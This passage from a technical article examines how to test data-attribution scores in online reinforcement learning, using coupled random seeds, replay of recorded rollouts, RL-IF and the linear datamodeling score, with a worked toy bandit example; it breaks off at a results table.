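Step 6 can save a lot of evaluation. With independent samples, measuring a behaviour with a 10% rate on 1,000 answers per model gave a standard error of 1.34 points on the difference. If two nearly identical models use the same random draws, most of their answers will be the same. When only 1% of the answers switch between showing the behaviour and not showing it, the standard error is about 0.32 points.

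Choosing a label means deciding which events count as the same in both runs, and Buffalo and colleagues say no program can automate that judgement. In their example, a patient's scheduled contact is with a different health worker in the second scenario. The draw for infection could be labelled by the appointment, so that both scenarios share it, or by the pair of people, so that they don't. The same choice arises for each token a language model generates. If the label includes the text so far, every token after the first difference gets a fresh draw. If it includes only the token's position, the two runs keep sharing draws, though how much this helps after the texts diverge depends on how the program turns a draw into a token.

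Buffalo and colleagues also suggest a placebo test. Simulating a vaccine with no effect should leave every outcome unchanged, so any change reveals a fault in the alignment, though an unchanged result doesn't rule one out. In GRPO, a natural placebo is a response from a group in which every response earned the same reward. Its advantage is zero, so removing it should leave the rest of training identical to the last digit, unless the loss contains other terms. Hardware rounding could spoil the match even when all the labels are right, so it makes sense to run the unaltered program twice first.

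### One pair and many pairs

In the lever game, the two learners share a random draw between 0 and 1 in each round, and each pulls left if the draw falls below its own probability of pulling left. In round 2, that probability is 0.731 for the learner that kept the first pull and 0.5 for the other, so they pull different levers only if the draw falls between these values, which happens 23% of the time. The table covers both remaining rounds.

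| What the shared draws produce | Share of pairs | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| both learners pull left, left | 37% | −0.064 |
| both pull right, right | 19% | −0.016 |
| one pulls left, left and the altered one right, right | 13% | −0.750 |
| both pull left, right | 8% | +0.116 |
| other combinations | 23% | −0.609 to +0.008 |

The average is −0.168, the same as with independent runs. The correlation is 0.64, and 21 pairs are enough to detect the effect, compared with 57 runs per group without pairing. With a very large control group, 27 independent runs would be enough, or 16 with the regression adjustment.

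One pair measures what the removal does to a run with those particular draws. If the program is fully deterministic, this measurement has no noise. If the original run used labelled draws, it can serve as one half of the pair, so only one more run is needed. But a single pair can be a very poor estimate of the average effect. In the lever game, it could put the effect anywhere from −0.750 to +0.116, and about one pair in seven has the wrong sign. Averaging over more pairs, each with a new seed, brings the estimate closer to −0.168.

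The effect in a single run also depends on random numbers that the recorded rollouts don't contain. Suppose a researcher knows that the original learner pulled left three times but has lost the random numbers. Many different draws could have produced those pulls, so under the shared-draw rule, the effect of removing the first pull is −0.064 with probability 59%, −0.750 with 22%, −0.204 with 10% and −0.609 with 9%. Changing the rule that turns draws into actions could also change these single-run effects, but it would not change the average effect.

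Ilyas and Engstrom have already tested attribution scores on fixed datasets with the training randomness held fixed. Each training example has a weight of 1, and its MAGIC score is the derivative of the finished model's output with respect to that weight, computed through the whole of training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls this derivative the metagradient and explains that a single metagradient can predict the effect of removing any subset of the data, by adding up the entries for the removed examples. It cites the MAGIC results as evidence that these predictions are almost perfect.

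Ilyas and Engstrom point out that even perfect knowledge of the average effect doesn't tell us what would have happened to any particular model. This is a strong argument for fixing the randomness when checking a score, at least when the score is meant to describe one model.

### Small removals

Shared random numbers do not always help. Glasserman and Yao trace the benefit to monotonicity, meaning that both systems respond to a change in a draw in the same direction, and continuity, meaning that similar systems given the same draws produce similar results. For certain queueing systems and performance measures, they prove that sharing draws is the best of the schemes that keep each system's sampling method fixed and link each draw only to its counterpart in the other run. They advise checking what happens when events change order. In a queue with two classes of customer, faster arrivals in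 one class delay the other, and sharing draws may then increase the variance. Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, found such an increase in simulations of a typical inventory model, where shared draws produced a negative correlation. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee monotonicity either, since a draw that selects a good word under one policy may select a bad one under another. But a negative correlation would be surprising for two policies whose training differs by one episode.

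Continuity matters more here, because most removals are small. Let $h$ be the size of a change to the system. Glasserman and Yao show that with independent runs, the variance of the difference need not shrink as $h$ does. With shared draws, it goes to zero if each run's result is continuous near the starting point, even if the range over which this holds varies from run to run. If every run's result is Lipschitz continuous over the same fixed range, and the bound on the slope has a finite second moment, the variance shrinks at least as fast as $h^2$.

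The effect usually shrinks in proportion to $h$, and the number of runs needed is proportional to the variance divided by the squared effect. With independent runs, an effect ten times smaller therefore requires a hundred times as many runs. In the smooth case, the number of pairs needn't grow. Sampling from a list of tokens or levers falls between these two cases. A small change in the probabilities rarely changes any choice, but when it does, the result can jump. The chance of a jump is proportional to $h$, so the variance is too, and an effect ten times smaller requires about ten times as many pairs.

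To illustrate a small removal in the lever game, we can shrink the first pull's update by 1% instead of removing it entirely. The two learners then pull the same levers in about 997 pairs out of 1,000, and $\rho$ is about 0.995. The average effect is only −0.0015. Detecting it would take nearly 800,000 runs per group with independent seeds. With coupled seeds it would take about 3,900 pairs, which is about 200 times fewer but still a lot of runs.

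Those 997 pairs account for less than a tenth of the average effect, and the rest comes from the three pairs in a thousand in which the learners diverge. A researcher who ran 16 pairs would have a 95% chance of seeing no divergence, and would probably report a small, precise and wrong effect. The figure of 16 pairs at $\rho = 0.99$ assumes that the differences are roughly normal, but with small removals in a language model they may be far from normal. It seems wise to record how many pairs had any difference in actions before trusting their standard error.

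The same jumps limit what MAGIC's approach could do in online reinforcement learning. A derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, and when the random draws are fixed, such a change doesn't switch any tokens. The metagradient of a coupled run would therefore include the optimization effect but miss the sampling effect, even though the run collects its own rollouts. This is less of a problem for robots whose actions are a mean plus scaled noise, because with shared noise their actions change smoothly with the policy, provided the simulated physics has no jumps either.

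### Two studies with shared seeds

No published study appears to have checked attribution scores for online reinforcement learning against coupled retraining. The closest evidence on how well coupling works comes from two studies that shared random numbers for other purposes.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, used reinforcement learning to train a simulated government and 100 simulated households. In one version the government could set taxes and spending, and in the other it could also pay a universal basic income. For each of three government objectives, Sharma trained both versions on the same 22 seeds (44 runs per objective) and measured how the two versions' outcomes correlated across seeds.

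| Government's objective | $\rho$ for economic output | $\rho$ for wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|
| output | 0.917 | 0.681 |
| output and equality | 0.993 | 0.963 |
| equality | 0.951 | 0.910 |

Under the combined objective, basic income reduced the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and from −0.097 to 0.018 without it. For output per person, the paired interval was about ten times narrower, a reduction that would take about a hundred times as many runs without pairing. Sharma obtained the unpaired intervals by analysing the same runs as if they were unrelated, so the comparison shows only how pairing affects the analysis of these 44 runs. It has not been confirmed with separately seeded runs.

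These correlations are encouraging because the intervention was large and each run covered the whole of training, but they probably don't apply to forked runs. Sharma suggests that learning settles into one of a few fiscal regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that basic income only causes adjustments within it. This is supported by the average output of the two versions on one seed, which typically differed by less than 15% of the variation between seeds. But the seed in this study also controlled the initial conditions, which two runs forked from a checkpoint share whether or not their random draws are coupled. Some of the variation that cancelled in Sharma's comparison would therefore be absent from forked runs, and the remaining variation might correlate much less.

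The estimates are also imprecise. With 22 seeds, the correlation of 0.681 could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.86 if outcomes are roughly normal. Within that range, simple pairing could be either better or worse than using a large independent control group. The study used one simulator and one kind of intervention, and Sharma leaves open how far the result extends to others.

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, shared random numbers within a single training run. The study used GRPO, with eight attempts per request, to train a two-billion-parameter language model to handle customer requests in a simulated back office where some tool calls failed at random. In the paired design, all eight attempts faced the same pattern of failures, while the model's choices stayed independent. Following Buffalo and colleagues, Sakib labelled each failure by the tool, the record it concerned and how often the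 model had called it. The label left out the wording of the call, so rephrasing a call could not change whether it failed. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCred*, train a video generator in a similar way, comparing alternative prompts under the same generator seeds.

Sakib defines the luck share, $\lambda$, as the fraction of the variance in an attempt's reward that the environment's randomness explains. If two attempts share that randomness, their rewards have correlation $\lambda$, and the variance of the difference is $1-\lambda$ times what it would be with independent randomness, as in the retraining formula. The luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 at the start of training and 0.44 to 0.53 at the end. These are correlations between single attempts under one policy, so they give little direct evidence about retrained models. But they suggest that sharing only the environment's randomness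 would leave much of the noise in place, and that a coupled check should also share the policy's sampling draws.

A better comparison of rewards need not make the training gradient less noisy. Sakib derives an exact condition for a second kind of noise, in which the grader marks a correct attempt as wrong with probability $q$. Let $G$ be the number of attempts in a group, $C$ the set of attempts that were really correct, $S_i$ the gradient of the log-probability of attempt $i$, $\bar S$ the mean of these gradients over the group, and $g$ the group's training gradient under an errorless grader. For $q$ between 0 and 1, sharing the grader's errors reduces the total variance of the gradient if and only if

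$$G^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^2\big] < \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\in C}\|S_i-\bar S\|^2\Big].$$

A shared error removes the gradient of the whole group, while an independent error affects only one attempt. Sharing errors therefore helps when the gradients from successful attempts point in different directions and have a small sum, and hurts when they point the same way.

Sakib's counterexample uses a policy with two equally likely actions, one earning a reward of 1 and the other 0, with groups of eight and a 10% error rate. Sharing the errors cuts the variance of the reward difference between two attempts from 0.495 to 0.450. But every success pushes the single parameter in the same direction, and the variance of the gradient rises from 0.0026 to 0.0058. Anyone coupling retraining runs should therefore measure $\rho$ on the final target function, because closely matched rewards in the first rounds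 don't guarantee less noisy final measurements.

The condition held in the trained model at all eight checkpoints that Sakib examined, with the left side between 19% and 27% of the right. Sharing random numbers reduced the gradient variance by 21% to 30% for grader errors and by 40% to 63% for tool failures. The effect on learning was much less clear. With tool failures, paired training ended with a success rate of 66.8%, compared with 61.8% for independent random numbers, and the gains on the three seeds were 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. Sakib's preregistered criterion required an improvement on every seed, measured over the whole learning curve, and one seed fell just short. With grader errors, the learning curves hardly differed. Sharing also had a drawback under tool failures: slightly more than half of the paired groups received eight identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from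 them, compared with 13% of the independent groups.

Three seeds on one small model in one artificial office are not enough to tell whether paired training learns faster, but one result is useful for retraining checks. When Sakib repeated one of the grader-error runs on a different type of accelerator, the score for the whole learning curve was 0.902 instead of 0.852, on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap is far larger than the average difference of 0.003 between the two designs. A single repetition cannot show that the hardware caused the gap, but it is a good reason to run both halves of a coupled pair on the same type of machine with the same software.

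## Repeating the updates on recorded rollouts

Even with coupled seeds, the few pairs in which the two runs choose different actions can account for most of the average effect and most of its noise. Replay avoids this problem because the altered run never chooses actions. The researcher keeps the rollouts that the original run collected, deletes the sample being tested, and repeats only the parameter updates, with the minibatches in the same order. The difference between the two final models is the optimization effect, which is the same every time apart from hardware rounding.

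One replay per episode is therefore enough, whereas a check with fresh rollouts could take thousands of runs. Even a tiny effect is measurable because no chance variation hides it. Replay needs only the logs and a checkpoint, not a simulator. It also saves the computation of collecting rollouts, which took between 4% and 44% of an ordinary training round in the six control tasks that Liu and colleagues timed.

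With PPO, the ratio $r$ no longer starts at 1 from the second round on, because the buffer contains the original policy's action probabilities and the altered policy's are slightly different. If the PPO variant penalizes distance from the old policy, the researcher also has to decide which policy counts as old. If the original run's policy is used, the penalty pulls the altered model back towards the original and shrinks the effect. When Liu and colleagues replay filtered data in their own training method, they measure the distance from the altered run's policy instead.

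### Replay-LOO and the horizon test

*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* makes replay the definition of influence. If $D_1,\dots,D_T$ are the recorded buffers, its replay-LOO quantity is in essence

$$\text{replay-LOO}(z;f) = f\big(\theta_T^{-z}(D_1,\dots,D_T)\big) - f\big(\theta_T(D_1,\dots,D_T)\big),$$

where both runs train on the same buffers except for the deleted sample. The target function uses rollouts from a later, better-performing policy. With the buffers fixed, training amounts to supervised learning on a long, ordered dataset, so existing attribution methods apply. The paper reports a strong correlation between its scores and the measured effects of retraining. That is good evidence that the scores capture the optimization effect, but it can't tell us anything about the sampling effect, which its definition excludes.

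Liu and colleagues ran a similar test over horizons of one to five rounds. They held the rollouts fixed, removed samples, repeated the updates, and compared the measured effects with scores from TracIn and RL-IF. TracIn agreed well with the measured effects at a horizon of one round but failed over longer horizons. RL-IF's agreement was high and declined only slowly. Liu and colleagues describe this pattern without giving correlation values or naming the environment, so their report supports the ranking of the two methods but not an estimate of the gap between them.

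### How RL-IF follows a removal

RL-IF tracks the difference $\Delta$ between the parameters of the altered run and those of the original. Removing a sample from a minibatch of size $b$ creates an initial difference of $\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(z)$, the opposite of the step that the sample would have caused. Every later gradient step then changes the difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = (I - \eta H)\,\Delta + B\,\Delta_{\text{start}}.$$

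Here $H$ is the curvature of the loss, averaged over the minibatch, and $\Delta_{\text{start}}$ is the difference between the two runs at the start of the current round, when the policy collected its data. The first term is the optimization effect. In a direction where the loss has curvature $\lambda$, a step multiplies the difference by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the difference shrinks where the loss curves upwards and grows where it curves downwards.

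The second term is the sampling effect. The matrix

$$B = -\eta\;\text{avg}\big[\nabla\ell(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)^\top\big]$$

estimates how the average gradient changes when the policy makes some actions more likely and others less. It applies only from the round after the removal. At the end, the score is the inner product of the final difference with the gradient of the target function. Liu and colleagues compute the recursion backwards from the final model, which gives the scores of all occurrences in a single pass.

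In the lever game, the parameter is the log-odds of pulling left, and removing the first pull lowers it by 1. The learner then replays its recorded left pulls. The table shows the effect on the probability of pulling left.

| Rounds followed | Replay | TracIn | RL-IF without the sampling effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.231 | −0.250 | −0.197 |
| 2 | −0.112 | −0.250 | −0.108 |
| 3 | −0.064 | −0.250 | −0.062 |

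TracIn is slightly better at one round, but its estimate stays the same as training continues. The update divides by the probability of the pull, so each recorded left pull moves the altered learner further than it moved the original, and the gap between them closes. If later training shrank every sample's effect by the same factor, TracIn's scores would be too large but would still correlate perfectly with the measurements. Its failure in the horizon test suggests that later training changes samples' effects by different factors.

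In this game, the second term of the recursion restores exactly what the first term takes away. The full version of RL-IF therefore carries the shift of 1 in the log-odds forward unchanged, whichever levers the learner pulls.

### Data from a policy that would not have existed

The main objection to replay is that the altered policy would not have collected the recorded data. Suppose an early episode teaches a model to write long answers. Without that episode, the model might have kept writing short ones, but the replay still trains it on the long answers that the original model later wrote. The removed episode therefore still affects the altered run through those answers.

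Rege makes the omission precise by splitting the average effect in two. Let $c$ be a possible continuation, meaning everything the learner might collect after the removal. Let $Q(c)$ be its probability when the learner keeps the sample and $Q'(c)$ its probability without it. Then

$$\Delta(z) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q}\big[\text{replay effect on } c\big] + \sum_c \big(Q'(c)-Q(c)\big)\, f\big(\theta_T^{-z}(c)\big).$$

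Rege proves this for a small change in the sample's weight, and simple algebra gives the version for a full removal. Replay omits the second term, which is large when the removal shifts probability between continuations that end in very different places.

The lever game has only four continuations after the first left pull:

| Recorded pulls in rounds 2 and 3 | Probability of this record | Final probability of left, first pull kept | Final probability of left, first pull removed |
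|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.617 | 0.907 | 0.843 |
| left, right | 0.114 | 0.181 | 0.298 |
| right, left | 0.080 | 0.695 | 0.702 |
| right, right | 0.189 | 0.172 | 0.157 |

The average effect of removal is −0.028 under replay and −0.168 with fresh pulls, so replay misses five-sixths of the effect. Averaging over more recorded runs would not help, because −0.028 is already an average over every possible record.

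Replay can even get the sign wrong. Rege's proof uses a learner that starts with a 0.25 probability of pulling left, pulls left, earns a reward, and moves to exactly 0.5. Its learning rate in the second round is above 1. The sign reverses for a full removal of the first pull if both levers always give a reward and that rate is 1.5. If the record shows a left pull in round 2, the final probability of left is 0.953 for the original learner and 0.993 for the learner without the first pull. If it shows a right pull, the probabilities are 0.047 and 0.043. Both records were equally likely, so under replay the removal raises the final probability of left by 0.018 on average. With fresh pulls, the removal lowers it by 0.219.

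The reversal happens because a recorded left pull gives the altered learner twice as large a push as it gives the original learner, so the altered learner overtakes the original. Choosing for itself, the altered learner would have pulled left with a probability of only 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the original. Rege's informal explanation is that a pull that earns nothing steers the learner towards the better lever. Under the paper's own update rule, a pull without reward changes nothing, but the theorem doesn't depend on this explanation.

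A second-round learning rate of 1.5 is extreme, since one pull can take the learner from choosing evenly between arms to choosing one almost every time. The example shows that replay and fresh sampling can give opposite answers about whether a sample helped, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Why more replays cannot fix it

Rege proves that replaying more than the single recorded run is not enough, in general, to recover the missing term. This holds even if the researcher knows the probability of every possible continuation of the original run and can replay each one with the sample at any weight, which is far more than anyone could compute for a real model.

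The proof needs only two rounds and two actions. With the first update kept, the learner's single parameter $\theta$ is 0, and with the update removed it is −1. In round 2, the learner goes left with probability

$$\sigma(\gamma\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\theta}},$$

where $\gamma$ controls how strongly the choice responds to the parameter. The last update sets the parameter to 1 after a left and to 0 after a right, whatever it was before. The target function is this final value.

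When the learner keeps the first update, it goes left half the time for every value of $\gamma$. The replays are also the same for every $\gamma$, because a recorded left always ends at 1 and a recorded right at 0, with or without the first update. All the replay information is therefore identical, and the replay effect is zero. The true effects differ:

| $\gamma$ | Chance of left without the first update | Effect of removal |
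|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | +0.381 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.119 | −0.381 |

The replay information is the same in all three cases but the correct answers differ, so no attribution method based on that information alone can be right in all three. The missing information is $\gamma$, which determines what the altered learner would have done but does not affect the original data.

### When logged data suffice

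If the two outcomes are actions that the learner chooses, a researcher who has the policy can find $\gamma$ by checking how likely the altered policy is to go left. Rege uses this to get a positive result for what he calls the action-only class, in which the learner's parameters affect future data only through its choice of actions. The next situation and the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, but not directly on the parameters.

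The researcher replays each recorded continuation without the sample, and weights the result by how much more or less likely the altered policy was to produce it:

$$w = \prod_{\text{later actions}} \frac{\pi_{\text{altered}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(a\mid s)}.$$

The probabilities of situations and rewards cancel, so we can compute the weights without knowing how the environment works. In the lever game, the left-left record gets a weight of 0.59 and the right-right record gets 1.93. Weighting the four replays moves their average from 0.640 to 0.500, and the effect becomes −0.168, the same as with fresh pulls.

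To use this method, the researcher must know the update rule and the policy, and must be able to compute the target function for the altered models from the logs. Every continuation that the altered policy could produce must also have been possible under the original policy. This holds when a language model samples from its full distribution, but it can fail when the sampler excludes unlikely tokens, because removing training data may change which tokens it excludes.

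Many training setups probably belong to the action-only class. A simulated robot's physics depends on its movements, not on the model's weights, and a program that checks answers to sums receives only the answers. A curriculum that picks harder prompts whenever the model does well on a private test would fall outside this class, because the model's parameters then influence the prompts in a way the logged answers don't capture. Rege shows that if such a dependence is unknown, data from the original process cannot determine the effect.

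The method also needs many continuations from the same starting point, and one training run supplies only one. The control group of reruns with nothing removed would provide them. The same reruns could serve every episode in the round without any new rollouts, though each episode would need one replay per rerun. But the weights make some reruns count for much more than others. In the lever game the loss is modest, with 100 reruns worth about 76 equally weighted ones. In the toxicity experiment of Liu and colleagues, each round produced 64 answers of 30 tokens, so the weight has 1,920 factors per round. Removing a single answer should leave most factors very close to 1, but over hundreds of rounds a few reruns could still dominate the average.

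### Is the sampling effect usually small?

Defenders of replay can reply that the omitted term rarely matters. Liu and colleagues support this with a theorem about their recursion. Over $H$ later rounds, let $C$ be the product of the matrices that carry a difference forward with both effects, and $A$ the product with the optimization effect alone. Then

$$\|C - A\| \le \big((eH)^{\alpha}-1\big)\prod_{t}\|A_t\|, \qquad \alpha = \frac{G\sqrt{L}\,\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}.$$

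$G$ bounds the size of the loss gradients, $\Lambda$ bounds the curvature, and $L$ measures how strongly the collected data depend on the policy's parameters. If $\alpha$ is small, the factor in front is roughly $\alpha(1+\log H)$, which grows very slowly with the horizon.

The slow growth depends on a learning rate that falls quickly. In the $h$-th round after the removal it must be $\eta_0/(Mh)$, where $M$ is the number of gradient steps per round, and $\eta_0\Lambda$ must be below 1. With a constant rate, the same argument only limits the factor to $(1+\rho)^H-1$, which grows exponentially. Here $\rho$ is the bound for a single round:

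$$\rho = G\sqrt{L}\;\frac{(1+\eta\Lambda)^M-1}{\Lambda\,(1-\eta\Lambda)^M}.$$

Liu and colleagues list one learning rate for each task, and their measurements for Ant do not meet the condition on $\eta_0$. Twenty passes through the buffer take at least 20 gradient steps, so $\eta_0$ is at least 0.002, and its product with the measured curvature of 2,400 is at least 4.8. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, but the Ant and HalfCheetah runs used Adam, which rescales each parameter's steps.

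Liu and colleagues use the diagnostic ratio $\eta\sqrt{L}/\Lambda$ to contrast FrozenLake with the robots. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the single-round bound, calculated from the same measurements with one gradient step per pass, the fewest possible.

| | FrozenLake | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature $\Lambda$ | 1.3 | 65 | 2,400 |
| Response of the data $\sqrt{L}$ | 2.4 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
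| Learning rate $\eta$ | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Diagnostic ratio | 0.0092 | 0.000018 | 0.0000005 |
| Single-round bound $\rho$ | 0.13 $G$ | 0.03 $G$ | 90 $G$ |

Ant's ratio is far lower than FrozenLake's, but its bound is far higher unless $G$ differs enormously between the tasks. High curvature lowers the ratio but loosens the bound. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a small sampling effect in Ant, although a loose bound doesn't imply that the effect is large. The ratio looks more like a description of these three environments than a test that would work on a fourth.

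In the remaining experiment, the two versions of RL-IF predicted the effect of removing groups of samples about equally well on Ant and HalfCheetah. The experiment covered two rounds, so the sampling effect could act only on the second round's data. Each removed group had 4,096 steps, as many as a whole round, so the groups presumably mixed steps from both rounds. Steps from the second round could not influence later data collection.

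The experiment also compares two estimates, and the one for the sampling effect is crude. Liu and colleagues calculate $B$ from action probabilities in the states that the original policy visited, which ignores how the removal changes the states that the robot reaches. For a walking robot, that could be a large part of the effect. This is not a problem for a language model that gives one answer per prompt, because its answers don't affect which prompts it gets. Equal scores therefore show that this estimate added nothing over two rounds, but the true sampling effect could still be substantial. Liu and colleagues say that the sampling effect need not be small everywhere, and they leave open when it becomes dominant.

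Rege's analysis gives a better reason to trust replay over short periods. For a two-armed bandit whose probabilities stay between $c$ and $1-c$, with learning rates of at most $c/(1-c)$, he proves that the gap between the average effect of a small change in weight and its average replay is at most

$$\frac{K\,(T-t)}{16c^3}\;\eta_t\sum_{u>t}\eta_u,$$

where $t$ is the round of the sample, $T$ the last round, and $K$ the steepest slope of the target function. The gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate, but it can grow with the square of the number of remaining rounds. Halving the learning rate and training for twice as long leaves the bound where it was.

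The lever game behaves similarly. With a learning rate of 0.05, replay captures 90% of the average effect over three rounds, compared with 17% at 0.5. If the learner trains for 30 rounds at the lower rate, the share falls to a little under a quarter. Replay is probably adequate for an episode from the last few rounds of a run with a low learning rate, but there is little reason to assume this for an episode from early in a long run.

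### Measuring the sampling effect directly

Researchers do not have to settle this by argument, because a coupled run and a replay together measure the sampling effect. From one checkpoint and one seed, they would need three results:

- $O$, the target function after a run that keeps the episode;
- $R$, its value after replaying that run's rollouts without the episode;
- $C$, its value after a run without the episode that collects its own rollouts with the same random draws.

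The optimization effect is $R-O$ and the sampling effect is $C-R$, and they add up to the coupled effect $C-O$. The sampling effect includes the interaction between the two. Averaged over many seeds, $C-R$ estimates the second term in Rege's split. No published study appears to have reported $C-R$ for online reinforcement learning.

In the lever game, the two learners pull the same levers in about 70% of pairs, and $C-R$ is then exactly zero. When the original learner pulls left twice and the altered one pulls right twice, $R-O$ is −0.064 and $C-R$ is −0.687. Over all pairs, $C-R$ averages −0.140. A researcher who already has the coupled pair needs only one more run, the replay, to get this breakdown.

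For PPO, the replay has to recompute the action probabilities and the critic's predictions using the altered run's own policy and critic. If it keeps the original values while the coupled run computes new ones, $C$ and $R$ will differ even when every action is the same, and the difference will falsely appear as a sampling effect. With recomputed values, a language model that samples the same tokens gives identical results in the replay and the coupled run, so the researcher can compute them as a single run until the first token differs. A robot's actions vary continuously with its policy, so the two runs separate slightly in the first round after the removal.

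The same approach could locate the rounds in which the sampling effect arises. Rege defines intermediate effects in which the altered policy collects the data for $L$ rounds after the removal, and then a second learner, which kept the sample but otherwise trained on the same data, takes over. With $L=0$ this is the average replay effect, and with $L$ equal to the number of remaining rounds it is the full effect. If the result stops changing once $L$ reaches two or three, short reruns, which take much less compute, would be enough for episodes like the one tested.

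## Removing groups of episodes and scoring the predictions

Most single episodes have effects too small to distinguish from seed noise. In their main test, Liu and colleagues therefore removed thousands of records at once and compared the measured effects with the sum of the removed records' attribution scores.

### Why groups are easier to measure

Suppose that the effects of removing single records have a standard deviation of $s$ across $n$ records, and that removing a group has an effect equal to the sum of its members' effects. If a researcher draws many random groups of $k$ records, the variance of the group effects is almost exactly

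$$k\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)s^2.$$

For groups of 4,096 out of 8,192 records, this comes to $2{,}048\,s^2$. Groups differ from one another about 45 times as much as single records do, so telling them apart takes about 1/2,000 as many runs. The factor is 45 rather than 4,096 because above-average and below-average effects largely cancel within a group.

The best argument for removing groups is that it lets a researcher estimate how closely the scores of single records track their effects without measuring those effects individually. The correlation between summed scores and summed effects across random groups is about the same as the correlation across single records, because grouping multiplies both variances and the covariance by the same factor. This holds only if the effect of removing a group equals the sum of the effects of removing each of its records alone.

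### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) designed the standard group test, in *TRAK*, for models trained on fixed datasets. They argued that a good attribution method should predict what a model would do after training on a different selection of the data. They objected that judging the top-scoring examples by eye is subjective, that measuring true leave-one-out effects can take a prohibitive amount of computation, and that success on a side task, such as finding mislabelled examples, may depend too much on the task.

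Let $a_i$ be the score of example $i$, and let $S_1,\dots,S_J$ be random subsets that each contain the same fraction of the training set. The researcher trains a model on each subset, giving parameters $\theta(S_j)$. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is

$$\text{LDS} = \text{Spearman}\Big(\big\{f(\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{J},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j} a_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{J}\Big).$$

Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks of the predicted and measured values, so it is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order and about 0 if the predicted order is unrelated to the measured one. One can equally well sum the scores of the removed examples and compare the sums with the measured changes, because the kept and removed scores together add up to the same total for every subset.

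Suppose six episodes, A to F, have scores of −4, −2, −1, +1, +2 and +3. Each score is the predicted change in a robot's success rate, in percentage points, when training leaves out that episode. The researcher removes five groups of three episodes.

| Removed | Predicted change | Measured change | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −7 | −3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, E | −4 | −0.5 | 2 | 4 |
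| A, C, F | −2 | −2.0 | 3 | 2 |
| B, D, E | +1 | −1.0 | 4 | 3 |
| D, E, F | +6 | +1.5 | 5 | 5 |

The ranks differ by 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 6. The LDS is

$$1-\frac{6\times 6}{5\,(5^2-1)} = 0.7.$$

This looks good, but with only five groups, random scores would do at least as well about 12% of the time.

The LDS would still be 0.7 if every score were a hundred times larger or 5 points higher. Because all groups have the same size, adding 5 points to every score shifts all the predictions equally and doesn't change their order. But all six scores would then be positive, predicting that removing any of the episodes helps. A high LDS is therefore no evidence that the scores have the right sign for single episodes.

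Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets containing half the data, and averaged the five outputs for each subset. They then averaged the LDS over 2,000 test examples, each with its own scores. Tests in reinforcement learning often have only one target function, such as expected return, so the LDS can't be averaged in this way. With 100 groups and one target, the LDS of random scores has a standard deviation of about 0.10.

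### Adapting the test to online training

In online training, each rerun starts from a checkpoint rather than from scratch, and the researcher has to choose which units to group for removal. Individual records are the simplest choice, but they work poorly for questions about episodes. If an episode supplies 200 of 8,192 records and each group takes half of all records at random, about 95% of groups will contain between 86 and 114 of the episode's records. Removing any group then removes roughly half of every episode, so no rerun shows the effect of removing a whole episode.

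Drawing whole episodes solves this problem. It also makes the group effects vary more if records from the same episode tend to have similar effects. With 200 records per episode and a correlation of only 0.05 between their effects, the variance of the group effects would be about eleven times as large as with randomly drawn records.

For GRPO, the safest unit to remove is a prompt with all its responses, because removing one response can change the advantages of the others. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* defines influence for whole training prompts. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) applies the classical influence function to individual samples, and a group test of such scores would have to keep the original advantages. In a long run, whole rounds could also be units, but removing a round means skipping a complete set of updates.

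Records from later rounds are harder to remove. Suppose a group contains record 17 of round 1 and record 17 of round 2. The rerun leaves out the round 1 record, which changes the policy. The changed policy then collects a new buffer for round 2, which no longer contains the original round 2 record.

The program could delete whatever now occupies slot 17, but the score describes the original record, and the new one may come from a completely different situation. If half the records in every group are replaced this way, even perfect scores would reach a correlation of only about 0.7, because half of the variance in the predictions comes from records that the reruns never contained. This assumes enough repeats for the effects of the replacement records to average out. Coupled seeds would reduce the problem for a language model, because many slots would still hold the same answer.

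Alternatively, the program could keep the recorded buffer for round 2, as *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* does for single samples, but this excludes the sampling effect. It seems better to draw every group from one round and resample only the rounds after it, so that the scores and measurements refer to the same data. Testing several rounds then requires a separate set of reruns from each round's checkpoint.

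With coupled seeds, the first repeat for every group should use the same seed, the second repeat should use a different shared seed, and so on. Ranking the groups doesn't require control runs, because subtracting the same baseline from every result doesn't change the order.

Large groups also complicate removal. If half of the records get a weight of zero and the divisor stays the same, the gradients become about half as large. Adam scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so it soon restores the steps to nearly their former size, and the remaining records count for more than before. This change is similar for all groups of the same size, so it probably distorts the sizes of the effects more than their order.

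### The test on Ant and HalfCheetah

Liu and colleagues ran the group test on these two simulated robots, using the PPO variant that penalizes distance from the old policy. They covered two consecutive rounds and drew 100 random groups of 4,096 records. For each group, they did 32 independent reruns without those records, resampled the later rollouts with the updated policy, and averaged the change in validation loss. They did this for three seeds. The table gives the mean correlation between summed scores and measured effects, with standard errors.

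| Score | Ant, Spearman | Ant, Pearson | HalfCheetah, Spearman | HalfCheetah, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
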